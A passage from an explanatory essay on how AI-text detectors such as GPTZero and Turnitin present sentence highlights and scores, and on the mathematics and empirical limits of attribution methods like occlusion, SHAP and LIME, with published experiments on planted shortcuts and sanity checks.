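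For long documents, the software also cuts the text into windows that don't overlap and combines their scores into one. Adam and colleagues mention the average, the median and the maximum as possible ways to do this, but don't say which one GPTZero uses. If three windows score 0.10, 0.20 and 0.99, the average is 0.43, the median 0.20 and the maximum 0.99. If GPTZero uses the median, the result would have been the same had the third window scored 0.21, so highlighted sentences that raised that window's score from 0.21 to 0.99 would not have changed the document's score.

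The team did test versions that based the verdict on the sentence scores, averaging them and calling the document human, mixed or AI depending on the result. On 40,000 documents of all three types, these versions were less accurate than the one that learned "mixed" as a separate class. That is a good reason to reject them, but a teacher could have traced their verdicts back to the highlighted sentences with simple arithmetic.

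GPTZero has described its ordinary highlights in incompatible ways. Its *Understanding AI Detection Results with Deep Analysis* says that they only show which sentences look AI-written to the model, and that this and a sentence's importance to the verdict are "fundamentally different concepts". But its *For Developers* says that sentence highlights show "exactly which parts of the text contributed most to the classification". The first account fits the published architecture. The second might refer to the importance scores described below, but the data field it names is "highlight_sentence_for_ai", which suggests a simple label rather than a score.

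### GPTZero's Deep Scan

Deep Scan is the tool meant to measure importance. GPTZero seems to have also sold it as Deep Analysis and Advanced Scan. It gives each sentence *s<sub>k</sub>* a score δ<sub>k</sub> for how its presence affects the AI probability of the document *d*. Adam and colleagues adapted it from saliency, which measures how sensitive an output is to small changes in each token, and occlusion, which removes part of the input and runs the model again. The next section covers the theory of both.

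Deep Scan uses saliency to find the tokens that would most affect the prediction if they changed. It then imitates what GPTZero's users do to their own drafts, which is mostly to replace words with synonyms or delete them, and records how the prediction moves. The exact formula is secret. Plain occlusion would give

$$\delta_k = P(\text{AI} \mid d) - P(\text{AI} \mid d \text{ without } s_k)$$

If removing a sentence lowers the AI probability from 0.87 to 0.80, that sentence's score is 0.07. If removing it raises the probability, the score is negative. GPTZero's current display uses yellow for sentences that pushed the result towards AI and green for those that pushed it towards human. In an example from the paper, the detector confidently labelled a GPT-4 text AI, although one sentence in the second paragraph pushed the result towards human, an effect that a phrase list cannot show.

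The paper defines these scores by each sentence's effect on the whole document. Adam explains in *How We're Making Advanced Scan Highlighting Even More Accurate* that the tool used to analyse the final document score, but in a long text the other sentences masked the effect of any one. The tool now measures each sentence's effect on the score of its own chunk, which is several hundred tokens long. One benefit is that editing the conclusion no longer changes the colours in the introduction. The drawback is that a dark yellow sentence may have changed its chunk's score a lot but the verdict very little, depending on how GPTZero combines the chunks.

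Adam shows the improvement on a text by the AI model Claude. The old version coloured the text a faint, even orange. The new version shows much more orange, "as expected since the text is indeed AI-generated". This is an odd standard for an attribution, because the colours are supposed to show which sentences the verdict depended on, not whether the verdict was right. If the verdict depended on all the sentences about equally, so that removing any one made little difference, faint and even orange was correct. The new colours may well be more faithful to each chunk's score, but this example only shows that they are more plausible.

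### The company's deletion test

GPTZero has tested Deep Scan, whereas the vendors' pages report no tests of the phrase lists. Adam and colleagues took 100 documents from various domains and ranked each document's sentences by Deep Scan score. They removed the top 5%, then more, up to the top 50%, and measured how far the AI probability fell. They did the same with the sentence head's ranking. They write that the result "confirms the faithfulness of deep scan".

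They report no test in which they removed sentences at random, so the drops are hard to interpret. Cutting half the sentences from an essay leaves a short, disjointed text, and the score may fall for that reason alone. Suppose (with invented numbers) that removing Deep Scan's top half lowers the AI probability from 0.95 to 0.55. The ranking is barely better than chance if removing a random half lowers the probability to 0.60, but far better than chance if removing a random half lowers it only to 0.93.

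Comparing Deep Scan with the sentence head partly fills the gap, because it shows whether Deep Scan does better than the ordinary highlights. But this is a weak test, since GPTZero itself says that sentence probabilities don't measure importance. If Deep Scan does better, the result is mostly evidence against using the ordinary highlights as reasons.

The test is also somewhat circular. Deep Scan finds important sentences by editing words and measuring how the score changes, and the test checks them by deleting sentences and measuring the same thing, so some agreement is to be expected. The test is still informative, because effects that Deep Scan measured one sentence at a time might have cancelled out when the researchers removed many sentences together. The results cover 100 documents as a group, so they can't show how well the highlights fit one student's essay.

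Adam and colleagues are more careful in their limitations section, where they write that the important sentences are "at least correlated with detector predictions, even if they are not necessarily causal". This is too modest in one respect. If deleting a sentence and rerunning the same model lowers the score, the deletion caused the drop. It remains uncertain whether the detector responded to the content of the sentence or to the gap it left. An outsider with access to the detector could run a random control to help separate these, as a later section explains.

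GPTZero's promises to users have varied as well. In August 2026, Adam, in *A New Dawn of More Meaningful AI Text Detection*, told them to expect faithful highlighting, so that removing a section marked human raises the AI score, "and vice versa". The Deep Analysis article had warned that removing a sentence marked as important for an AI verdict won't always lower the score, because "other sentences fill the void". The older statement is safer, and GPTZero's current support page is closer to it, saying that unhighlighted sentences can still affect the result and that editing the whole document can change the score more than editing the highlighted parts.

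Gray has a much firmer connection to the verdict than the other colours. Since a model release on 1 August 2026, GPTZero's detector has masked headings, and its report shows them in gray. If the masking works as Adam describes, the detector ignores these headings, so they can't have influenced the score. He made the change after finding that, in rare cases, the verdict had depended on a text's headings. The previous model labelled one AI text "mixed" with its headings and "human" without them.

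### Highlights and the remapped score

GPTZero's remapping step changes low-confidence "AI" and "mixed" predictions to "human" before the probabilities appear on the screen. Adam and colleagues justify it partly by noting that most users never set their own threshold. They also wanted the percentages to be better calibrated, so that predictions made with 80% confidence would be right about 80% of the time. On 27,000 samples, the step reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy only slightly, from 7.4 percentage points to 7.0.

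Suppose the network gives an essay 0.45 for AI, 0.30 for human and 0.25 for mixed (invented numbers). AI leads only narrowly, so the remapping may change the verdict to "human". If Deep Scan analyses the network's own output, it will highlight in yellow the sentences that raised the AI figure to 0.45, even though GPTZero decided that figure was too uncertain to act on. A teacher who sees a human verdict above an essay with yellow sentences may then conclude that the detector caught something.

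The paper does not specify whether Deep Scan uses the probabilities from before or after the remapping. The later change to chunk scores suggests that it uses those from before, at least for long documents, because the software combines the chunks and then remaps the result. If so, the highlights cannot show when the remapping changed the verdict.

### Share of the text and confidence

The percentage at the top of a report also has more than one meaning. For Turnitin, it is the share of evaluated sentences that scored above the threshold. Turnitin doesn't evaluate lists, headings, references or tables, so the figure can differ from the share of the page that is highlighted. Sheridan tells its staff that Copyleaks' percentage is also a share of the text, and that 100% doesn't mean the software is certain. Pangram reports a share too, so a result of 30% on a ten-page paper refers to about three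 pages, and it gives its confidence separately.

GPTZero's percentage is a measure of confidence, so "100% AI" means the model is confident that AI wrote the whole document. GPTZero's *How to Understand Your AI Scan Results* gives the example of a human article polished by ChatGPT, which scored 4% AI, 57% mixed and 39% human. None of those figures is a proportion of the article. Adam explains in *How the Best AI Detector Provides Interpretable Scores* that a prediction of 79% should ideally be right for 79% of the documents that get similar predictions.

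The percentage of sentences flagged as AI-written doesn't show how confident the detector is. If 26 of an essay's 30 sentences score above Turnitin's threshold, the report gives 87%, whether they barely passed it or all scored 0.99. Conversely, a confidence figure such as "90% mixed" doesn't show whether AI wrote two sentences or twenty.

People understandably confuse them, since the same confusion appears even in the guidance. On a promotional page, GPTZero offers to estimate "what percentage of your text" is likely to be AI-generated, which contradicts its support pages. UW-Superior's *Canvas*, a guide for the university's staff, describes Turnitin's figure as an average of segment scores, which can be very different from the share of sentences above the threshold. If half the sentences score 0.9, half score 0.5, and the threshold is 0.7, that share is 50%, while the average sentence score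 is 70%.

The student's report gave 87% and highlighted four sentences. If her essay has 30 sentences, those four are 13% of it, and at that share Turnitin would have shown neither a percentage nor a highlight. So the 87% is probably a confidence score, and the four sentences are probably the ones that a tool like Deep Scan ranked highest. A teacher who reads 87% as the share of sentences written by AI will think AI wrote 26 of the 30, and may search the essay for the other 22.

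## The mathematics of attribution methods and their limits

Researchers have proposed dozens of attribution methods besides saliency and occlusion, the two behind GPTZero's Deep Scan. Two of these methods can give the same sentence very different scores even when the software works correctly. A toy detector that looks for only two phrases can show why.

The OR detector and the AND detector each check a text for only two phrases, A ("plays a crucial role") and B ("it is important to note"). Each gives a score of 1 if it flags the text and 0 if it doesn't. The OR detector flags a text that contains at least one of the phrases, while the AND detector requires both. The student's essay contains both phrases, so each detector gives it a 1.

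### Occlusion and gradients

Occlusion computes a part's attribution as the detector's score for the whole text minus its score with that part removed. Removing A from the student's essay leaves B, so the OR detector still gives a 1, and A's attribution is 1 − 1 = 0. B's attribution is 0 for the same reason. With the AND detector, removing either phrase lowers the score to 0, so each phrase has an attribution of 1.

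The zeros are correct because deleting either phrase alone would not have changed the verdict, even though the OR detector responds only to these two phrases. GPTZero describes this behavior when it warns that other sentences can fill the gap left by a deleted one. The same thing can happen with more than two phrases or sentences. For example, a detector might flag any essay that contains at least three of four stock sentences. If an essay contains all four, deleting any one doesn't change the verdict, but deleting any two clears the essay.

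Gradient saliency uses tiny changes instead of deletions. A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers, and the gradient is the rate at which the score *f* changes as one of those numbers, *x<sub>i</sub>*, changes:

$$\text{saliency}_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

Each number that represents a word has its own rate, so the software has to combine the rates, for instance by adding them up. The toy detectors have no such numbers, so we let *a* and *b* stand for how fully phrases A and B are present, from 0 to 1. The OR detector is then *a* + *b* − *ab*, and the AND detector is *ab*. When both phrases are fully present, the rate for A is 1 − *b* = 0 under OR and *b* = 1 under AND.

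Saliency matches occlusion here only because the formulas are so simple. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods by Sarpong and Commey (2026), gives an example where the two differ widely. Take the score 1 − e<sup>−5*x*</sup> at *x* = 1. Removing the feature (setting *x* = 0) lowers the score by 0.993, but the gradient at *x* = 1 is only 0.034, because the curve is nearly flat there and a tiny change in *x* barely changes the score. A detector's score may also be flat when its confidence is very high, and saliency would then be close to zero for every word in the essay.

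Calculating a gradient also requires the detector's weights, so only the vendor can do it for a closed system. Occlusion and the next two methods need only the detector's scores.

### Shapley values and LIME

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. For a text, imagine starting from an empty page and adding the parts one at a time, noting how much each one raises the score when it arrives. A part's Shapley value is its average contribution over every possible order:

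$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(S \text{ and } i) - f(S)\bigr]$$

Here *n* is the number of parts, *S* runs over every set of parts that leaves out part *i*, |*S*| is the size of the set, and *f*(*S*) is the score when only those parts are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in *S* come before *i*. With two phrases there are only two orders:

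| Order | OR: A adds | OR: B adds | AND: A adds | AND: B adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, then A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Each phrase gets a Shapley value of one half under both the OR and AND detectors. These values add up to the score of 1, a property called completeness. The occlusion scores add up to 0 under OR and 2 under AND. Occlusion is one term of the Shapley sum, the one where every other part is already present in the text.

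SHAP is the usual name for methods that calculate or estimate Shapley values for a model. For an essay of 30 sentences, the exact calculation requires scoring 2<sup>30</sup> versions of it, more than a billion, so in practice SHAP scores only a sample.

LIME also scores many copies of the text with parts missing at random. It then fits a simple weighted sum to those scores, choosing the coefficients β that make this total as small as possible:

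$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\bigl[f(z) - (\beta_0 + \beta_1 z_1 + \dots + \beta_n z_n)\bigr]^2$$

Each *z* is one copy, with *z<sub>i</sub>* equal to 1 if the copy contains part *i* and 0 if it doesn't. The weight π(*z*) is larger for copies closer to the original. The coefficients are the attributions, and LIME normally adds a penalty that limits how many are large. The fitted sum is a surrogate model, and LIME fits a new one for each text.

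The student's two phrases allow four copies of the text, one with both phrases, two with one phrase each, and one with neither. If all four have equal weight and there is no penalty, LIME gives each phrase a coefficient of ½ for both detectors. The fit is poor for both. For OR, it predicts 1.25 for the full text and 0.25 for the copy with neither phrase, when the true scores are 1 and 0. With invented weights of 1 for the full text, 0.5 for each copy with one phrase, and 0.1 for the copy with neither, the coefficients become 0.2 each for OR and 0.8 each for AND.

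| Method | OR detector | AND detector |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Gradient saliency | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Shapley value | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| LIME, equal weights | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| LIME, closer copies weighted more | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.8 and 0.8 |

So a setting that users never see can move LIME's result most of the way from the Shapley value to the occlusion value. All the numbers in the table are correct, but they measure different things. Occlusion tests whether the score would have been different without this one phrase, while the Shapley value divides the credit for the score among the phrases. If the student wants to know whether leaving out "plays a crucial role" would have changed the verdict, she needs occlusion. If she wants to know which parts of a long essay the detector responds to at all, LIME or SHAP would be more useful, because occlusion can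 miss both phrases.

There is some proof that LIME would find them. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) works out LIME's coefficients for classifiers that only check whether certain words are present. The words the classifier looks for get large coefficients and the rest get small ones. For tabular data, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) shows that LIME recovers a linear model's coefficients up to a common factor and ignores any columns the model doesn't use. But it can produce misleading artefacts for models that divide the data into blocks, as decision trees do.

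### What it means for a phrase to be absent

All of these methods except saliency compare the text with versions that have parts missing, and someone has to choose what replaces those parts. In the toy example a phrase is either present or absent, but in a real essay, removing "plays a crucial role" from "Education plays a crucial role in society" leaves "Education in society", which isn't a sentence.

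Suppose, using invented numbers, that the essay scores 0.87 as written and 0.70 with the phrase deleted. It would score 0.80 with "Education matters in society" and 0.88 with "Education serves as a cornerstone in society". The phrase's attribution is then 0.17, 0.07 or −0.01. Each is a correct occlusion score against a different baseline, which is whatever represents the phrase's absence. With the last baseline, the phrase counts in the student's favour because it slightly lowers the score. Sarpong and Commey argue that such differences are proper behaviour, and become a fault only when someone hides the baseline or presents the result as the one true attribution. Detector reports normally highlight sentences without stating the baseline.

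SHAP often fills in the missing parts of a text from other texts. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) describes two standard ways of doing this. The interventional version draws the missing parts at random, regardless of what remains, while the observational version draws them from texts that share the remaining parts.

The choice between the interventional and observational versions can determine whether a phrase the detector ignores gets blamed. Suppose a detector checks only for A, and that A and B always appear together, in half of all texts. The average score is then ½, so the student's score of 1 leaves ½ to explain. The interventional version assigns all of it to A and none to B. In the observational version, the presence of B implies the presence of A, so either phrase alone raises the expected score to 1, and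 each gets ¼. If stock phrases tend to occur together in AI text, as seems likely, the observational version would spread the blame to phrases that the detector doesn't check for but that often appear alongside those it does.

The interventional version avoids this, but only by scoring texts that contain A without B, which nobody writes in this example. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, examine what goes wrong with such unnatural texts. They imagine a network trained to judge whether single words are positive or negative. To explain its verdict on a word, the software replaces the word with a special mask token and compares the two scores. The mask never appeared in training, so its score depends largely on accidents such as the network's random initial weights. Those accidents therefore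 affect every explanation.

When the software changes the text and the same network gives a lower score, the change caused the drop. Hase and colleagues accept this. They object that people expect an importance score to reflect what the network learned from its training texts, when it partly reflects how the network happens to react to text unlike any of them.

They also measured how much the way words are removed affects accuracy. They trained ten copies each of the language models BERT and RoBERTa on two sets of labelled texts, then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random in five different ways. Since the same words were missing each time, any difference in accuracy had to come from how they were removed. The mask token and a setting that makes the network ignore a word reduced accuracy the least. Replacing words with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than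 the mask did, for BERT on one of the datasets. For RoBERTa, deleting words outright, as an outsider testing a commercial detector would have to do, lowered accuracy by up to 4.72 points more than the best method did.

To address this, Hase and colleagues also train the network on copies of the training texts with random words missing, so that texts with gaps are no longer unlike its training data. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by only 0.7 points on average over six datasets, while accuracy on texts with missing words rose by as much as 22.9 points. The drop in the model's confidence after removing the most important words also tended to be smaller than before, by 24 points on one dataset. This suggests that the gaps themselves caused part of the original drop, although the retrained model may rely on different words.

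Only a vendor can retrain its detector this way. An outsider can reduce the problem by removing whole sentences instead of scattered words, because an essay missing one sentence is still fairly normal prose. A deceptive developer can also exploit unnatural inputs, as a later section explains.

### What a user can infer from an attribution

If SHAP assigns one half to A and one half to B, those numbers don't show whether deleting A would clear the student. It would if the detector flags the text only when both are present (AND), but not if either is enough (OR). Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that this problem is far more general.

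Their theorems apply to methods that are complete and linear. A complete method's attributions add up to the difference between the model's score for this input and its average score over the baseline. When a model is the sum of simpler models, a linear method gives it the sum of their attributions. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from the baseline to the input. (On both toy detectors, with an empty text as the baseline, Integrated Gradients gives ½ and ½, like SHAP.) The theorems also require that the model could be any member of a moderately rich class of functions, which neural networks easily satisfy. Under these conditions, a user who relies on such an attribution to infer how the model behaves can do no better than random guessing. This includes inferring how the score responds to changes near the input, or whether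 the model uses a feature that it shouldn't.

A detector with a single feature is enough to illustrate the idea of the proof. Let *x* be the share of sentences in an essay that contain a stock phrase, let the baseline be spread evenly from 0 to 1, and let the student's essay have *x* = 0.75.

- The first detector's score is simply *x*.
- The second detector's score is 0 up to *x* = 0.25, rises in a straight line to 1 at *x* = 0.5, then falls in a straight line to 0.5 at *x* = 1.

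Both detectors give the student 0.75, and both have an average score of 0.5. With only one feature, completeness requires the attribution to be 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25 for both. But adding one more stock phrase would raise her score on the first detector and lower it on the second. Someone who takes a positive attribution to mean "fewer stock phrases would have helped" is therefore right about the first detector and wrong about the second, and no other interpretation of 0.25 can tell the two apart. Linearity extends this result to many features, because a model can be a sum of such curves, one for each feature.

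The theorem proves that these methods *can* fail, and the second detector is unusual. A trained detector may well behave more like the first, in which case SHAP's sign would be a good guide. But a user would need to know the shape of the detector's score to tell, and in a closed system only the vendor can examine that in full.

The theorem limits what a user can conclude from SHAP's output. Some descriptions of the result go further than the proof. Sarpong and Commey, for example, present it as showing that no method can have a short list of reasonable properties all at once, so that disagreement between methods is unavoidable, even though SHAP is both complete and linear.

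The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients, because they aren't complete. In the example, they give the right slopes, 1 and −1, but these hold only for tiny changes. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users decide exactly what they want to know and then run the model on changed inputs. Scoring an essay with *x* = 0.8 gives 0.8 on the first detector and 0.7 on the second, which answers the question for that change.

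An experiment by Hase and colleagues gives this advice some support. They looked for small sets of words that would preserve a classifier's prediction with all other words removed, and allowed each method about 1,000 runs of the model per explanation. Random search, which tries sets of words at random and keeps the best, beat LIME in 9 of 10 comparisons. It had an advantage because it could choose its answer using the same measure that scored the methods, but a user with a well-defined question has that advantage too.

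A follow-up, *Sum-of-Parts* (2023), argues that attribution can also fail for very simple functions if they contain even one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features together. Removing A and B together lowers the toy score by 1 under both OR and AND, so the group score can't distinguish the two detectors. But unlike occlusion, it doesn't hide the phrases under OR.

Günther and colleagues use a different argument to reach a bleaker conclusion. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions the model could be, measured by how well functions in that set can fit random labels. By this standard, gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree. SHAP becomes informative if the user knows that the tree has few levels, and gradients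 do if the user knows that the score changes slowly and smoothly. A developer could disclose this information, or could vouch that an explanation also holds for all inputs near the one being explained.

This is a demanding standard, and it concerns what someone learns about the model as a whole. The student's question is only about her own verdict. The statement "Without this sentence, your essay would have scored 0.80" would be true and useful to her, even though she would learn almost nothing from it about the detector's other verdicts.

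### How much the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared six methods on real data: LIME, a version of SHAP and four based on gradients. For text, they used a neural network that sorts news sentences by topic. They took each method's top 11 words, about a quarter of an average sentence, and checked what share of them two methods placed at the same rank. For most pairs, the share was under 10%.

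This measure is strict, so a low score doesn't mean that the methods disagree almost completely. If two methods pick the same 11 words in the same order, except that one puts the first word last, every rank differs and the agreement is zero. With about 44 words to choose from, random rankings would agree on about 2% of ranks. The correlation between complete rankings, a less strict measure, was roughly 0.4 to 0.6 between LIME and the other methods and 0.2 to 0.4 between SHAP and the others. So the methods' rankings all had something in common, but a user who switched methods would often have seen different words at the top.

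The disagreement also depended on the size of the parts. LIME and SHAP had a correlation of 0.90 on images cut into large patches, while two of the gradient methods had a correlation of 0.001 on individual pixels. Krishna and colleagues didn't test whether methods agree better about sentences than about words, but they may if text behaves similarly, which would favour highlighting sentences.

They also asked 25 data scientists who use these methods at work, and 21 had often run into disagreements. In a second study, participants saw pairs of conflicting explanations and chose which one to rely on. They picked SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, but 86% of the responses about how to resolve a conflict were either an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or some form of "I don't know".

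More recent work has found the same pattern outside text. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit-risk models, reports that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features. But there were only 17 features in all, so two random lists of ten would share about six. LIME's top feature ranked eleventh in SHAP, so the main reason given to a loan applicant would have depended on which method was used.

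*GRANITE* (2026) attributes such conflicts to how a method fills in missing features and how it counts features that work together. It looks for regions of the data where neither choice matters and the explanations agree. The toy detectors have such a region. If an essay contains only phrase A, occlusion and the Shapley value both give A exactly 1 under OR, because the score depends on A alone. But agreement is weaker evidence when two methods share their assumptions. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that methods satisfying the usual axioms, such as completeness and linearity, tend to produce similar attributions. If SHAP and Integrated Gradients highlight the same sentence, each is therefore only partly independent confirmation of the other.

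### Different models with the same verdicts

Explanations can also conflict because they describe different models. Suppose that A and B always appear together in real texts. The OR detector, the AND detector and a detector that checks only for A then give identical verdicts on every real text. But in the student's essay, A and B both have occlusion scores of 0 for the OR detector and 1 for the AND detector. For the detector that checks only for A, A's score is 1 and B's is 0.

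*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds something similar with real data. SHAP and LIME gave systematically different attributions for linear models and models built from decision trees, even where the two types made identical predictions. The paper also proves that, under its assumptions, more data would not remove the difference. If a vendor explained its neural network's verdicts using a surrogate model, such as a set of decision trees trained to imitate the network, the explanations could be wrong even if the surrogate matched every verdict in a test.

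Retraining causes the same problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features carry nearly the same information, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete. (A complete ranking always puts one feature above the other, which is different from SHAP's completeness property.) Suppose a vendor trains its detector twice and, by chance, the first version checks only for A and the second only for B, with equal accuracy. A faithful ranking would put A first for the first version and B first for the second, but a stable ranking has to be the same for both, so it must be wrong about one of them unless it ranks A and B as tied. The paper includes a computer-checked version of its four-line proof.

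The paper proposes averaging the attributions over many trained models, which in this example would leave A and B tied. That makes sense for a researcher who wants to know which phrases help identify AI text in general. It doesn't help the student, because one version of the detector scored her essay, and an average over versions that nobody ran on it would be less informative about that score.

### The case for narrow questions

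*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) compares explanations to statistics such as the mean or the p-value, which reduce something complicated to a few numbers. A statistic is useful if people know exactly which question it answers. Attribution methods are all supposed to show which features are "important", but they give such different results that they can't all be measuring the same thing. Bordt and colleagues conclude that many of these methods have no clear interpretation, and expect people to misread the results. People often misinterpret even p-values, which do have a precise meaning.

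Sarpong and Commey are more forgiving. In their view, a disagreement between two methods is evidence about the model only if both were applied with the same choices, such as the same baseline. Otherwise it reflects the choices. They propose a checklist of ten things to report with any attribution, including the exact score being explained, the baseline and the method's known failures. By this standard, zeros from occlusion and halves from SHAP are both acceptable, provided that each is reported with a statement of what it measures.

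This defence is sound, but it helps some methods more than others. "Deleting this sentence lowers the score from 0.87 to 0.80" is a plain statement that a teacher can understand and check. "This sentence's average contribution is 0.07 over all orders of adding sentences to an empty page" is just as precise, but a teacher is unlikely to want to know it. The defence doesn't apply at all to a label such as "important" beside a coloured sentence, because the label doesn't specify which of these statements it stands for.

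Bordt and colleagues prefer two kinds of explanation whose meaning is clear from the start. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different verdict. An anchor is a set of features that, if kept, nearly always produces the same verdict. For the student's essay, A alone is an anchor under OR, but AND needs both A and B, so anchors can distinguish the two detectors and SHAP can't. However, *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022) found that the anchor returned by the standard software could depend on how many times a word was repeated, even though the classifier only checked whether the word was there.

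When there are only a few parts, we can examine the scores directly instead of using a formula. The student's four highlighted sentences can be present or absent in 16 combinations, so scoring those 16 versions of her essay would show whether any of the sentences mattered alone, and whether they can substitute for each other, as in OR, or depend on each other, as in AND.

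## Experiments on classifiers that researchers could open

The mathematics shows how attribution methods can go wrong, but not how often they do on real networks. To measure that, researchers need a classifier whose reasons they already know. Nobody outside the vendor knows a commercial detector's reasons, and the vendor may not either. But researchers can train their own classifier to rely on a feature they choose, then check whether an explanation of its verdict includes that feature.

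### Planted shortcuts

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, did this with text. They took two collections of reviews labelled positive or negative, and one of Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or harmless. They copied some of the texts, inserted made-up tokens that occur nowhere else in the data, and labelled each copy according to the tokens, whatever the rest of the text expressed. The copies made each collection 20% larger. The team then trained networks on the mixture, using one of these rules each time:

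- A single token decides the label.
- A token decides the label only if another special token is also in the text.
- Two tokens are both present, and their order decides the label.

These networks labeled at least 99.7% of new texts containing the tokens correctly in every test. Networks trained only on the original texts got 50%, the same as guessing. Nothing else in the new texts predicted the labels, so the networks trained with the tokens must have based their verdicts on them.

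The team then ran several attribution methods and measured their precision. For a one-token rule, precision is how often the planted token came top of the ranking. For a two-token rule, it is the share of the top two places that went to planted tokens. These are the results for the language model BERT over all nine combinations of collection and rule:

| Method | Lowest precision | Highest precision |
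|---|---|---|
| Gradient, combined by length | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gradient, combined by averaging | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| LIME with 3,000 altered copies | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients, mask token as baseline | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| Integrated Gradients, padding token as baseline | 0.14 | 0.79 |

Both gradient rows use the same gradients and differ only in how the software combines a word's rates into one score. Taking the square root of the sum of the squared rates found nearly every planted token, while averaging the rates, which lets positive and negative ones cancel out, missed more than half.

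The better gradient method also failed on an LSTM, an older type of neural network. Its precision was between 0.50 and 0.56 for all the two-token rules, so it typically found one token and missed the other. A vendor that says it uses "gradient saliency" therefore leaves out most of what a user needs to know. LIME was less erratic, but on average it did worse when it deleted words than when it replaced them with a placeholder token.

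The planted rules were also easier to find than many real ones, because each depended on one or two words that a highlight can mark. Bastings and colleagues doubt that a person could spot even a simple rule about grammar and position from a dozen highlights. The stray spaces in GPTZero's dataset of scientific papers pose the same difficulty. If a detector relied on them, a tool that colours words could only colour the words next to the spaces, and a reader would look for something wrong with those words.

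### Networks with scrambled weights

A simpler test needs no planted answer. If an explanation describes what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the explanation. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tried this on image classifiers. They replaced the weights with random numbers, one layer after another, and compared the heat maps before and after. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which the networks memorised with over 95% accuracy. These networks could only guess on new images, so they had learned no general patterns for a heat map to show.

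Plain gradients changed greatly in both tests, as they should. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while calculating the gradient, produced nearly the same map no matter how many layers the team scrambled. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that traces outlines without a trained network.

Integrated Gradients gave a more deceptive result. Its map for a photograph of a bird still showed the bird's shape after the team had scrambled many layers. But the map's signs, which show whether each pixel counted for or against the verdict, soon had no correlation with those in the original map. Somebody looking at the picture would probably still have found the explanation convincing.

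Pangram's phrase scan would fail this test by design. If someone scrambled the detector's weights and an essay still got an AI verdict, the scan would list the same phrases, because it takes them from a separate count.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a 2021 reply, showed that the outcome depends on the images. It used pictures that contained more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object, and its maps differed visibly from those it produced for a random network. So a method can fail the test on one task and pass it on another, and a vendor would have to run the test on its own detector with the kind of text its customers submit.

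The test has since exposed a similar problem in newer tools. A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's internal activity into thousands of features, which researchers try to describe in words. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) applied such autoencoders to language models with random weights. Some of the features scored about as well for interpretability as features from trained models. A feature that is easy to describe may therefore have nothing to do with what the network learned.

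### Cues that nobody suspects

Bastings and colleagues knew which tokens to look for, but people inspecting an unfamiliar classifier usually don't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied that situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to every training image of one class. They counted a network as relying on the cue if adding it to other images switched more than 85% of them to that class. For comparison, they trained normal networks, for which adding the cue switched fewer than 10% of the images.

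When an image contained the tag and the network relied on it, the heat maps usually highlighted the tag. They often did so even when the network did not rely on it. The team scored each map by its similarity to an ideal one that marks only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. For plain gradients on the dog photographs, the average was 0.71 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.76 for networks that didn't. On hand X-rays the scores were 0.65 and 0.56, so the maps were slightly more informative there. None of the methods reliably revealed that a network relied on the blurred background.

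The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Without explanations, the median answer for a network that relied on a planted cue was 4. Among people who saw explanations but hadn't been warned about such cues, it was 3 for each of the three types of explanation tested, so the explanations made them more doubtful but didn't lead them to reject the network. Among people who had been warned, only one group rejected it, with a median of 2. That group saw scores for named concepts, including the planted cue.

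A teacher reading a detector's highlights is like the people who were given no warning. The experiments used images, though, and text may be different. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also disputes the general conclusion. It proposes another way to measure whether explanations reveal unknown cues, which can be used to compare all types of explanation, and concludes that some may work.

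### Three methods on three text detectors

The closest evidence on AI-text detectors comes from Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024), in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*. They tested SHAP, LIME and Anchor, the standard software for finding anchors, on 305 short answers to questions, half by people and half by ChatGPT. They used three open detectors:

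- a trained network released in 2023 to recognise ChatGPT's answers, which was 99% accurate on these texts
- a trained network released in 2019 to recognise the output of GPT-2, an early language model, which was 92% accurate
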